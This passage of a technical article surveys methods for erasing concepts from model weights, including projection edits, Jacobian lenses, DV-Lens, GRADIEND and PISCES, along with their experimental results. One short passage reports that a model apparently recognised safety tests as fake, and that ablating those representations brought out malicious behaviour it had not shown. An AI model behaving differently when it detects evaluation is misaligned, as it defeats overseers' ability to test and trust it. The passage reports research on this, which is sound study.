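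Newer designs have extra matrices that write to the residual stream and are easy to overlook. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the two smallest Gemma 4 models have per-layer embeddings. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) gives the formula for a model of the same kind, in which each layer computes an extra vector, partly from the token's embedding, and adds it to the stream through its own matrix. A script that edits only the attention output and MLP down projections would miss that matrix.

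In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) writes the layer's output as a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Each expert's output is multiplied by a single number, so the guarantee still holds if the editor projects the direction out of every expert's down projection, including those of experts the router rarely picks.

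**Rescaling after the writer.** Gemma 2 computes

h + Norm(Module(Norm(h))),

as *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) sets out, so a second normalisation stands between the writer matrix and the stream. Gemma 4, GLM-4 and OLMo 2 also normalise what their modules write. In *Peri-LN* (2025) the purpose is to limit how large the activations grow. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, which is a single number and therefore safe. It then multiplies each coordinate by a separate gain, which is not safe. With r = (0.6, 0.8), the output (4, −3) has no component along r. Gains of 1 and 2 turn it into (4, −6), whose component along r is 2.4 − 4.8 = −2.4.

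To fix this, the editor should project out Dr, scaled to length 1, instead of r, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains. This works because r·(DW′a) = (Dr)·(W′a). In the example, Dr is (0.6, 1.6) before scaling. The stream then receives nothing along r, but the edited model no longer matches run-time projection exactly, partly because the second normalisation enlarges what is left of the output. The editor also has to compute Dr separately for each module, because the gains differ between layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that the gains after the MLP grow almost steadily with depth in Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B.

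Vicidomini met the same problem when splitting Gemma 2's stream into the contributions of its modules. Recording each module's output before the second normalisation gave a median relative error of 0.94, and recording it afterwards reduced the error to 0.00000008. Layer names in the code can be misleading, because the layer named "post_attention_layernorm" in Llama and Qwen normalises the input to the MLP, not the output of attention.

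BERT and other models with the original transformer design are harder still, because they normalise the whole stream after each addition. The gains then also act on everything earlier modules wrote, so projecting r out of the writers can't in general keep it out of the stream.

An editor can check for all these gaps by running varied texts through the edited model and computing h·r after every module. Every value should be zero up to rounding if the edit covers everything. Otherwise, the editor can start looking for the gap at the first module with a nonzero value.

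### Editing what a module reads

The same projection on the other side of a matrix does something different. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives both forms, (I − rrᵀ)W and W(I − rrᵀ). If W is a matrix that reads from the stream, then

W(I − rrᵀ)h = W(h − (h·r)r),

so the module responds as if the component along r were zero, while the stream still contains it. Building a LEACE map into the query matrix is an edit of this kind. A write-side edit takes r away from every later reader, including ones nobody has examined. A read-side edit changes one reader and leaves the others alone, which allows a different direction for each.

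The attention output projection W_O is often square, so it can be multiplied by I − rrᵀ on either side, and the two are easy to confuse. The wrong product, W_O(I − rrᵀ), projects r out of the heads' internal activations, where the coordinates have a different meaning from those of the residual stream.

### Partial strength

To limit the damage to useful features that overlap with r, an editor can use

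W′ = (I − αrrᵀ)W,

which multiplies whatever W writes along r by 1 − α. A strength of α = 1 gives the full projection and α = 0.5 halves the component. Above 1 the component changes sign. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* found that subtracting more than the whole estimated component from the embeddings often improved erasure.

Below full strength, the weight edit shrinks the component along r but leaves some of it available to later modules. The edit is also no longer equivalent to run-time projection. Suppose the embedding carries 4 units along r and the next three modules write nothing along it. With α = 0.5, the weight edit halves the embedding's component once, leaving 2. Run-time projection halves it at the start and again after each module, leaving 0.25. A strength that works well at run time may therefore be much too weak when applied to the weights.

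### One direction, or one for each layer

The proof uses the same r in every writer. A single r often fits poorly because a concept's direction tends to rotate from layer to layer, as Henry's measurements showed.

Vicidomini found a similar drift in the direction that separates true statements from false ones. In one experiment, he took a block just after the layer where the separation was clearest and removed the part of its MLP output orthogonal to the current direction. In three of six models, the AUC in later layers (the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one) fell by 0.021 to 0.033. The removed part can't affect the score at its own layer, so later blocks must have turned it into something that affects the score there. Projecting out only the current direction leaves this part in place.

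Giving each layer its own direction accounts for the drift but loses the guarantee, because earlier layers can still write along a later layer's direction. To restore the guarantee at every layer, the editor would have to project every layer's direction out of the embedding and the first layer's writers, but only the last layer's direction out of the last layer's writers.

An edit without the guarantee can still change behaviour a good deal. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) reduced toxic language in GPT-2 medium by editing only the MLP down projections, from layer 11 of 24 upwards. For each layer they took the differences in activation between 500 toxic texts and their non-toxic counterparts, removed the part along the average non-toxic activation, and projected the two main directions of what remained out of those weights. Toxicity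 on prompts chosen to provoke it fell from 48.0% to 26.8%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 32.5.

Including the average activation in the edit reduced toxicity much further, to 9.9%, but it also raised perplexity to 94.9 and made the model produce nonsense. Choosing an edit by toxicity alone would therefore have selected a broken model. The average seems to carry information about common words that the model needs for any text.

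Swapping the labels in half of the pairs hardly changed the edit, because a swap only reverses the sign of a pair's difference, and rrᵀ is the same for r and −r. For the same reason, a projection can't remove one end of a scale and keep the other.

### The toy model

The toy model's stream is (a, b, 0) after module A and (a, b, a) after module B, where a is the unwanted feature, and its score is 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃. An editor who measures the feature just after A finds the direction (1, 0, 0). Projecting this direction out of both modules deletes A's copy of the feature but leaves B's, because B writes its copy at right angles to that direction. The final stream is then (0, b, a), and the score is a + b.

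An editor who measures the direction at the end finds (1, 0, 1)/√2. Projecting this out turns A's direction for a into (½, 0, −½) and B's into (−½, 0, ½). The two contributions cancel, so the final stream is (0, b, 0) and the score is b. With a = 2 and b = 5, the possible edits compare as follows.

| Direction projected out | Stream after A | Stream at the end | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 5, 0) | (2, 5, 2) | 11 |
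| (1, 0, 0), from both modules | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 2) | 7 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, from both modules | (1, 5, −1) | (0, 5, 0) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 0) from A and (1, 0, 1)/√2 from B | (0, 5, 0) | (−1, 5, 1) | 4 |
| The plane containing both directions, from both modules | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 0) | 5 |

Whether a single-direction edit works depends on where the direction is measured. Both edits satisfy the proof, but only the one measured at the end gives the right score. Even that edit leaves a in the stream between A and B, where another module could read it, because a is at right angles to the projected direction. Using each module's own direction overshoots, because B's edited output still subtracts something that A no longer writes. Edits in different layers can interact in this way even when each looks right by itself. Removing the whole plane works everywhere, but it removes two dimensions and any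 other feature in that plane.

### Removing a class from an image classifier

Read-side edits avoid some of these difficulties, because each reader can have its own direction. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, use them to make an image classifier forget a class such as "cat". Their method, DAMP, divides the network into five stages and edits the matrix that reads each stage's output:

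1. Average the activations for each class.
2. Take the forgotten class's average and subtract the part that a combination of the other classes' averages can reproduce. What remains, scaled to length 1, is the direction to remove. With several forgotten classes, orthonormalise their directions and collect them in a matrix Q.
3. Train a linear probe to separate forgotten from retained classes, and set α = (2 × probe accuracy − 1) × (stage number / 5).
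4. Replace W by W(I − αQQᵀ).

The second step preserves features the classes share, such as fur or a grassy background. The third step keeps edits small in early stages, where features tend to be general. A probe accuracy of 90% at stage 3 gives α = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The method computes all the directions from the original model and needs no retraining.

Hatami and colleagues tested this method on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed one class in each of five runs. On average, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 76.5% to 0%, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 73.9% to 76.5%, close to the 76.9% of a model retrained without the class. The rise makes sense because the classifier has one fewer class to confuse with the correct one.

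Those figures are little evidence of what changed inside the network, because forbidding the classifier to answer with the forgotten class also gave 0% on that class, with 77.8% on the rest. Hatami and colleagues therefore also measured how much harder the forgotten class became for a linear probe to detect, and subtracted any loss of accuracy on the other classes. When cats and dogs were the classes to be removed from a small convolutional network, DAMP came closer to retraining on this measure than the other methods did.

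The method also worked for removing nine classes one after another from the same kind of network. Accuracy on the classes forgotten so far never exceeded 0.1%. With a rival method that retrains on random labels, the network began recognizing earlier classes again, and accuracy on the forgotten classes reached 78% by the ninth round.

The method did badly when the convolutional network had to forget 5% of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes at once. Accuracy on the retained classes fell from 54.8% to 34.7%, while retraining kept it at 54.7%. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes that a class's average activation describes the class well and that classes are mostly linearly separable.

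They also raised α by hand in some runs, although the formula is supposed to need no tuning. For the transformer on Tiny ImageNet, they added 3.0 to every value. Taken literally, that puts α between 3 and 4, so the edited matrices respond to the forgotten direction with the opposite sign and two to three times the original strength. The 0% accuracy in those runs is therefore better evidence of pushing the network away from the class than of removing the class.

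## Jacobian-based removal: following the feature's effect through later layers

A Jacobian-based edit chooses a direction by its effect on the output, whereas linear erasure and static projection take their directions from the activations. The editor chooses a score, such as how strongly the model favours the word "Italy", finds the direction at an earlier layer that would change that score most, and removes it.

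Jacobian-based removal takes more work and is only worth doing if the direction that best detects a feature can differ from the direction through which the feature affects the output.

### Detection directions and output directions

A linear classifier can detect a feature from parts of the stream that later layers don't use. Suppose a feature adds 4 to the first entry of the stream and 1 to the second. Later layers read only the second entry, which also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. A linear classifier trained to detect the feature will rely almost entirely on the first entry. Projecting out that entry makes the classifier fail but leaves the model's output unchanged.

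Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *UNBIND*, built a method on this difference. They wanted to stop two code-writing models from reproducing 300 particular pieces of Python code, and they fitted two directions at a single layer. The detector is

w = C⁻¹(μ_f − μ_r),

scaled to length 1. Here μ_f is the mean activation on the code to forget, μ_r is the mean on the code to keep, and C is the sum of the two groups' covariance matrices plus a small stabilising term. This is much like Σ⁻¹s, the direction along which LEACE measures a feature.

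The output direction comes from gradients. At each position in the code to forget, Shan and colleagues recorded the activation h and the gradient g of the loss on the correct next token. Removing a small fraction η of h's component along a unit vector u changes that loss by about

−η(u·h)(u·g).

They chose the u that raises the average loss most. In the example above, if h = (4, 1) and g = (0, −2), removing part of the first entry does not change the loss, because g is zero there, while removing η from the second entry raises the loss by 2η.

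While the model runs, UNBIND subtracts the output direction wherever the detector's score passes a threshold, in proportion to that score. Across two models and two collections of code, this lowered the overlap between the models' output and the target code, measured by BLEU, by 97.3% to 99.1%. The models solved at most 2 fewer of the 164 problems on one programming test and at most 6 fewer of the 378 on another. The detector's direction and the output direction were only weakly aligned, and using the detector's direction for both detection and subtraction left more of the target code in the output in all four combinations of model and collection.

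This is good evidence for choosing the two directions separately, but not evidence of removal, because the weights never change. In one setting, the overlap score also fell to 0.004, whereas a model fine-tuned without the target code scored 0.091. A model that never trained on the code would still match some of it by chance, so a score this far below 0.091 suggests that the edited model is steering away from the target.

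### Pulling a score back through the layers

UNBIND takes its gradients from the loss on particular tokens. For a concept, the editor needs a score that stands for the concept as a whole. Let z be the final vector, just before the unembedding, and let s be a vector chosen so that s·z measures how strongly the output favours the concept. Let J be the Jacobian from some module's output to z. If that output changes by a small δ, then z changes by about Jδ, and the score changes by

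s·(Jδ) = (Jᵀs)·δ.

The vector d = Jᵀs is the pulled-back direction. To first order, only the component of δ along d affects the score.

Take a stream with two entries, in which a later module adds three times the first entry to the second. The score is the second entry at the end, so s = (0, 1). Raising the first entry by 1 at the earlier layer raises the score by 3, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 1, so d = (3, 1). Now suppose an earlier module has a column (1, 0), which raises the score by 3 for each unit of activation. Projecting d out of that column gives

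(1, 0) − 0.3·(3, 1) = (0.1, −0.3).

The later module turns the 0.1 into an extra 0.3 in the second entry, which cancels the −0.3, so the column no longer affects the score.

Ignoring the later module amounts to replacing J with the identity matrix. The direction is then s itself, (0, 1). The column (1, 0) is orthogonal to s, so the edit doesn't change it, and its full effect of 3 remains. In general, setting J to the identity treats a module's output as if it reached the unembedding directly.

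Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, pull back a slightly different quantity, which is the total probability P that the model gives to words expressing the concept. They show that the first-order effect of a small step v on P is the product of three numbers:

- **Capacity** is how much the step changes the token scores at all. Formally, it is the standard deviation of the changes in score, with each token weighted by its probability.
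- **Responsiveness** is how easily P can move in the current context.
- **Alignment** is the correlation between a token's being one of the concept's words and the step's raising its score.

Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), because the concept's words count as 1 and all other words as 0. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.1 when P is 0.01 or 0.99. The gradient of the probability is therefore weak when the concept already dominates the output, which is when an editor would most want to remove it. A score taken before the softmax, such as s·z, avoids this problem.

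To test the three factors, Shafran and Geva added difference-of-means directions for 50 concepts to the activations of four models. The effect on the concept's words was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, adding a concept's own direction could make the concept less likely. These experiments promoted concepts, so the numbers may not apply to removal.

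They also trained linear probes restricted to the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive. Median accuracy at detecting the concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering with the probes' directions worked 17% to 118% better, depending on the model. Much of an ordinary probe's direction thus seems to help detect the concept but have little effect on the output.

Their most worrying result for anyone editing weights is that the best output direction depends on the context. For most of the models, the directions that best promoted the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2, and in early layers they were nearly orthogonal. A direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of the alignment of the context's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers. A weight edit has to use the same direction for every input, so it can only target what the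 contexts have in common.

### The Jacobian lens

The usual way to find what contexts have in common is to average. The main example is the thousand-prompt average from *Verbalizable Representations*, a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer,

J̄ = the average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at this layer at position t).

The average includes every position t′ from t onwards, because a model may represent a word many positions before outputting it. Each row of W_U J̄ is the lens vector for one token. The vector for "spider" is J̄ᵀ times the row of W_U for "spider", which is the pulled-back direction of that token's score. The logit lens, an older technique, replaces J̄ with the identity.

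Editing activations along these vectors can change a model's reasoning as well as its choice of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its lens vector is active in the middle layers. Swapping the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" vectors changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

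*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also gives some of the strongest evidence that detection and output directions differ. The paper computes an ordinary concept vector by taking the activation after a request to talk about a concept and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. It then splits each vector into the part that 16 lens vectors can reproduce and the remainder. The lens part accounted for 6–7% of the variance. But in a task where the model thinks of an item and then names it, swapping the lens parts of two concepts put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

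In the main ablation experiment, the researchers projected out each of the ten most active lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers, whatever concepts they represented. They excluded tokens that the model was about to produce anyway. With the widest band of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near the maximum to near zero. Scores for multiple-choice knowledge, sentiment and finding an answer in a passage hardly changed, while translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Mathematics problems suffered less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

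During some safety tests, lens vectors for words like "fake" and "fictional" were active, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Narrower ablations that removed these vectors could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

All of these edits act while the model runs, and they can leave a feature partly in place. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An editor who projected out "Spanish" and tested the model only with questions about the language might wrongly conclude that the feature was gone.

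### DV-Lens: putting the direction into the weights

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, use averaged Jacobians to edit weights. Their procedure has four steps.

1. **Choose a concept vector.** For each concept, average the unembedding rows of its tokens, after multiplying in the gains of the final normalisation. Then subtract the mean of the other concepts' averages. The result is s. The subtraction means that anything which raises the scores of all the concepts equally has no effect on s·z.
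2. **Pull it back.** For each module, compute d = J̄ᵀs, where J̄ is the average Jacobian from that module's output to the final vector, and scale d to length 1 to get d̂.
3. **Rank the columns.** A column w matters more if w·d is large and if the activation that multiplies it tends to raise the concept's probability on a set of calibration prompts.
4. **Edit the top columns.** Replace each of them with

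w′ = w − λd̂(d̂·w).

With λ = 1 and every column selected, this is the static projection formula with d̂ in place of r. But d̂ comes from the output instead of the activations, and it differs from module to module. Cui and colleagues also edit at most 5% of the columns, so other columns can still write along d̂, and the stream is no longer guaranteed to contain nothing along the direction.

The edits apply to query, key and value matrices as well as both kinds of writer matrix. A query matrix doesn't write to the stream, so its d̂ is a direction in query space, and the edit changes where the head attends. Computing d directly takes one backward pass per prompt for each concept, which is far less computation than building the whole Jacobian.

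Cui and colleagues first tested whether the Jacobian predicts the effect of slightly increasing a column's activation. Across 720 cases from nine models, the predicted and actual changes in token scores had the same sign 98.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. Agreement was lowest for key matrices (94.7%) and highest for MLPs (99.7%).

The method was less accurate at predicting which tokens change most. Of the 64 tokens it predicted would rise or fall furthest, 40.7% were among the 64 that did. The tested formula uses the Jacobian of the specific prompt, so the averaged Jacobian may score lower than 98.0%. The difference could be large, because the best directions vary considerably between contexts in Shafran and Geva's results.

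**Removing concepts.** The main experiment covered 21 models and ten factual concepts, such as professions and countries. An ablation succeeded if the model's next 16 tokens no longer contained the original answer. The experiment counted only the 66 of 210 model-concept pairs in which the unedited model had given that answer. Editing 5% of the columns in all five kinds of matrix succeeded in 61 of these pairs. Replacing one concept with another succeeded in at most 23.

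In one example, editing 0.05% of the columns changed Llama-3.2-3B's description of William Herschel from an expert in astronomy to an expert in chemistry.

A count of 61 out of 66 is impressive, but there are several reasons to doubt that it measures removal:

- The success rule is lenient. Asked where the Grand Mosque of Paris is, Qwen2.5-3B originally placed it in the 10th arrondissement of Paris, France. After an ablation it still gave the 10th arrondissement but didn't mention France, and this counted as a success.
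- The edit is often not a projection. Cui and colleagues chose λ from values between 0.25 and 8, using the same ten concepts that they tested. At λ = 8, which they used in the Herschel example, the column's component along d̂ becomes −7 times its original size. That pushes the model away from astronomy, much as the large values of α in DAMP pushed an image classifier away from a class.
- The random control doesn't isolate ablation. Edits of the same size to other columns, in random directions, succeeded 3.13% of the time, against 30.82% for the real edits. Both figures pool ablation with adding and swapping concepts, and each random edit was drawn only once.

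Cui and colleagues also do not report testing whether a probe can still find the concept after the edit, or whether the edit affects unrelated skills. The experiment shows that the method finds weights that strongly influence a chosen answer, but it gives little evidence about what else those weights do.

### The toy model

In the toy model, where a is the unwanted feature and b is the signal to keep, the score 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ has gradient (2, 1, 1). Neither module changes what the other has written, so the pulled-back direction for both modules is also (2, 1, 1).

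Projecting this direction out of the three columns, with λ = 1, gives:

| Column | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's column for a | (1, 0, 0) | (1/3, −1/3, −1/3) |
| A's column for b | (0, 1, 0) | (−1/3, 5/6, −1/6) |
| B's column for a | (0, 0, 1) | (−1/3, −1/6, 5/6) |

The edited columns can no longer affect the score. If the editor changes all three, the score is 0 for every input, so the edit removes b's effect along with a's. Static projection could separate a from b because they lie along different directions in the stream. The gradient can't separate them because it only measures effect on the score, and both a and b affect it.

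So the editor has to choose columns. Changing only the two that carry a gives the final stream

(0, b − a/2, a/2),

and the score is b − a/2 + a/2 = b, as required. With a = 2 and b = 5, the possible edits compare as follows.

| Columns edited | Final stream | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 5, 2) | 11 |
| A's column for a | (2/3, 13/3, 4/3) | 7 |
| Both columns for a | (0, 4, 1) | 5 |
| All three | (−5/3, 19/6, 1/6) | 0 |

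The feature is still in the stream after the successful edit. Its contribution there is (0, −a/2, a/2), and a linear probe can recover a exactly by doubling the third entry. These two terms cancel only in this score. The second entry, which used to hold b alone, now also contains some of a, so anything else that reads it would start to depend on the unwanted feature.

Choosing columns is also harder in a real model than in the toy model, where we know which ones carry a. Ranking the toy model's columns by effect times activation, roughly as DV-Lens does, gives 2 × 2 = 4 for A's column for a, 1 × 2 = 2 for B's, and 1 × 5 = 5 for the column that carries b. Changing the top two would remove b and A's copy of a but leave B's copy. The contrast in s would help if b also raised the scores of rival concepts, because the subtraction would then cancel b's effect. In a real model, a single column may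 also carry several features.

### What an averaged Jacobian misses

A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but removing a feature is often a large change. In the earlier example where z₁ = h₁ + h₂², the slope with respect to h₂ is 4 at h₂ = 2. The Jacobian predicts that removing all of h₂ lowers z₁ by 8, but z₁ falls by only 4. High agreement for small changes, as in the DV-Lens test, doesn't rule out such errors.

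**Averaging over reference prompts can miss a feature.** If h₂ is 0 in every prompt used for the average, the slope is always 0 and the pulled-back direction leaves h₂ out. An editor who wants to remove knowledge about pathogens should therefore include prompts about pathogens. Slopes can also cancel when h₂ is active. If h₂ is 2 in half the prompts and −2 in the other half, the slopes of 4 and −4 average to 0, even though h₂ matters in every prompt.

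The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it has no ready-made vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens. DV-Lens can average over several tokens, but this still describes a concept by the words that the concept makes more likely.

Some features may not correspond to words. Sonnet 4.5 can track line length well enough to break lines in the right place, but no numbers appear among the top lens readings while it does so. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model had to state the length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

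In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens readings are mostly noise. In the DV-Lens test, the overlap between the tokens predicted to be most affected and those that actually were rose from 21.4% at the earliest layer sampled to 67.2% at the latest. Either early layers contain little that relates to particular words, or errors build up as the gradient passes back through many layers.

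An attempt to replicate the lens's advantage on GPT-2, a much smaller model, failed. On the version with 124 million parameters, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at identifying the model's next token at all 11 layers tested. On the version with 355 million, it did better at only one of 23 layers, and only slightly. Refitting it with 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. The Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is more damaging because it is meant to capture what a model may output later.

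This is a fair reason not to rely on the Jacobian lens in small models. It is weaker evidence about large models, partly because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Predicting the next token is also not the Jacobian lens's main purpose. Even in Sonnet 4.5, its next-token accuracy is near zero in most of the early layers, and its more interesting readings are intermediate steps like "spider".

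A modified version of the Jacobian lens, called the R-lens, gives better readings from the early layers of larger models. It treats some nonlinear parts of the network, such as the scale factor in normalisation, as constants during the backward pass, which reduces the build-up of errors. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens, but not until layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. Projecting out the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept also lowered accuracy more than projecting out the Jacobian lens direction on nearly all the models tested, so the early readings reflect something the models use. But the R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, so it doesn't account for the GPT-2 result.

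### An exact Jacobian for a single input

Treating nonlinear parts as constants can also make a Jacobian exact, though only for the input used to set those constants. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) fixes the scale factors in normalisation, the nonlinear factor in each activation function, and the attention weights at their values for a particular input, so that the remaining computation is linear. Multiplying the resulting "detached" Jacobian by the input embeddings reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. This worked for several families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

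The activation function Swish illustrates this exactness. It computes x·sigmoid(x), which at x = 2 is 2 × 0.881 = 1.762. Holding the sigmoid fixed gives a detached slope of 0.881, and multiplying this by 2 reproduces the output exactly. The ordinary derivative is 1.091, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.182 instead of 1.762. However, when x rises from 2 to 2.1, the ordinary derivative correctly predicts that the output rises by 0.109, while the detached slope predicts a rise of only 0.088.

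The detached Jacobian breaks down an output that the model has already produced, while the ordinary Jacobian predicts how the output will respond to a small change. An editor needs the ordinary Jacobian, because removing a feature also changes the scale factors, activation functions and attention weights that the detached version holds fixed. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed and must be recomputed for each new sequence. It could help an editor find where a particular answer came from, but it doesn't supply a direction that can be built permanently into the weights.

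### GRADIEND: learning the edit from weight gradients

DV-Lens takes gradients with respect to a module's output and then decides how to change the weights. *GRADIEND* (2025) introduced a method that takes gradients with respect to the weights themselves. The two gradients are closely related, because the weight gradient for a text contains the pulled-back direction d for that text. If a module writes the sum of its columns, each multiplied by an activation fᵢ, then the gradient of s·z with respect to column i is fᵢ·d.

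In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) illustrate the procedure with singular and plural pronouns. The editor collects sentences in which the model must predict "he", "she" or "it", and others in which it must predict "they". For each sentence, the software computes weight gradients for the correct word and for an alternative from the other group. A small network then learns to compress each gradient into a single number that separates the two groups, and to turn that number into a change to the weights. Adding this change to the original weights gives a permanently edited model.

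The size of the change is adjustable, but too large a change damages the model's general ability to predict text. By default, the software tries several sizes and selects the largest one that keeps a language-modelling score close to the original.

One clear advantage of GRADIEND over DV-Lens is that the editor needs only examples of the two groups and doesn't have to choose columns. It may also capture features beyond a fixed list of words. Drechsel and Herbold trained it on positive and negative words such as "great" and "sad", and it also separated words outside the training set, though less clearly than those in it.

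But GRADIEND basically moves a model along an axis, for example towards singular pronouns and away from plural ones. It adds the same change to the weights regardless of how much of the feature they contain, whereas a projection subtracts exactly the amount present. GRADIEND is closer to permanent steering than to removal because it isn't designed to find the point where the feature has no effect. The original paper also tested it together with INLP, which does delete directions.

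The same software can compare the weight changes for different features, which may help predict an edit's side effects. In a multilingual version of BERT, the direction for "he" and "she" was in some cases associated with masculine and feminine articles in German. An edit meant to reduce gender bias in English might therefore disrupt German grammar. Drechsel and Herbold had no control comparisons for these associations and treat them as hypotheses.

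## Finding features inside the weights and deleting them

An MLP's output is the sum of the columns of its down projection, each multiplied by an activation. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) calls these columns MLP vectors. A topic such as Harry Potter may be spread across many vectors, and any one of those vectors may also carry parts of unrelated topics. Deleting whole vectors therefore removes parts of other topics and probably still misses some of the intended one.

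A single direction in the residual stream is also a coarse target for a topic like Harry Potter, which covers characters, places, spells and plots. A model need not write all of these along one direction. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, an automatic search of the MLP layers found an average of 28 features per topic in Gemma-2-2B and 90 in Llama-3.1-8B. The search treated each layer separately, so some of these are probably the same feature at different depths, but that still leaves many features per topic.

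The alternative is to split the weights into smaller parts, find the parts that belong to the topic, and delete only those.

### Splitting a vector into features

The usual tool for the splitting is a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns a vector h into a long list of feature strengths,

m = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

where σ sets most entries to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of feature vectors:

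ĥ = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + b_dec.

Suppose a wizard feature has the vector w₁ = (1, 0), a castle feature has w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an MLP vector is v = 2w₁ + 5w₂ = (5, 4). Projecting w₁ out of v gives (0, 4), which also removes the 3 units along the first axis that come from the castle feature. Setting the wizard feature's strength to zero and rebuilding the vector gives 5w₂ = (3, 4), which leaves the castle feature intact. This advantage depends on the autoencoder finding the right split, because v alone doesn't show how much of its first entry comes from each feature.

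### PISCES

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, PISCES, applies this to the MLP vectors of a whole model:

1. **Find the topic's features.** Multiply each feature vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes or suppresses most. Keep the feature if more than four of those tokens are on a list of words for the topic, then check it by hand. For Greek culture, the researchers kept a feature whose top tokens were forms of "Greek" and rejected one that promoted many nationalities. They also dropped any feature whose removal badly hurt general knowledge.
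2. **Split the MLP vectors.** Run every MLP vector through an autoencoder trained on that layer's MLP outputs. For each feature, select the vectors in which its strength is at least a chosen fraction of the largest strength found in any vector.
3. **Change the strengths.** In each selected vector, set the feature's strength to −μ times that largest strength. Reverse the sign if the model normally multiplies the vector by a negative activation on texts about the topic.
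4. **Rebuild.** Decode the new strengths and put the result in place of the original vector.

The method leaves the other vectors alone because every rebuilding introduces a small error, and the errors add up.

The third step goes further than deleting the feature, which would only require setting its strength to zero. Gur-Arieh and colleagues searched over values of μ from 4 to 50. If the largest wizard strength in the layer is 2, μ = 4 changes the strength to −8 and turns the example vector into (−5, 4). This pushes the output away from wizards, as the large edit strengths in DAMP and DV-Lens did for their targets. Some of the edited model's answers seem to result from this push. After gambling was removed, Gemma answered a question about another word for legal gambling by discussing "legal grabbing", and after cannabis was removed, it described a compound in "cannibal".

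The tests had 50 open-ended questions on each of eleven topics, and a second language model graded the answers. The main comparison methods were RMU, which fine-tunes a model so that its activations on the target texts move towards a random direction; ELM, which fine-tunes it to respond to the topic as it would to a harmless alternative; and MEMIT, which edits individual facts. Every score below is a percentage of the unedited model's score.

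| Model and method | Target topic | Similar topics | General knowledge | Target topic after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
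| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

So the best result, 7.7%, is the share of its original accuracy on the topic that Llama kept, not the share of questions it answered correctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that PISCES improved specificity by up to 31% and robustness by up to 38%. These are percentage-point differences between scores like those in the table. The first is roughly the gap between PISCES and ELM on similar topics in Gemma, and the second is their gap after retraining in Llama.

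On Llama, RMU was about as good as PISCES on everything except resistance to retraining, so that resistance is the strongest point in favour of PISCES. But after PISCES, retraining on related texts from which the researchers had filtered out the answers still raised Llama from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original accuracy, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

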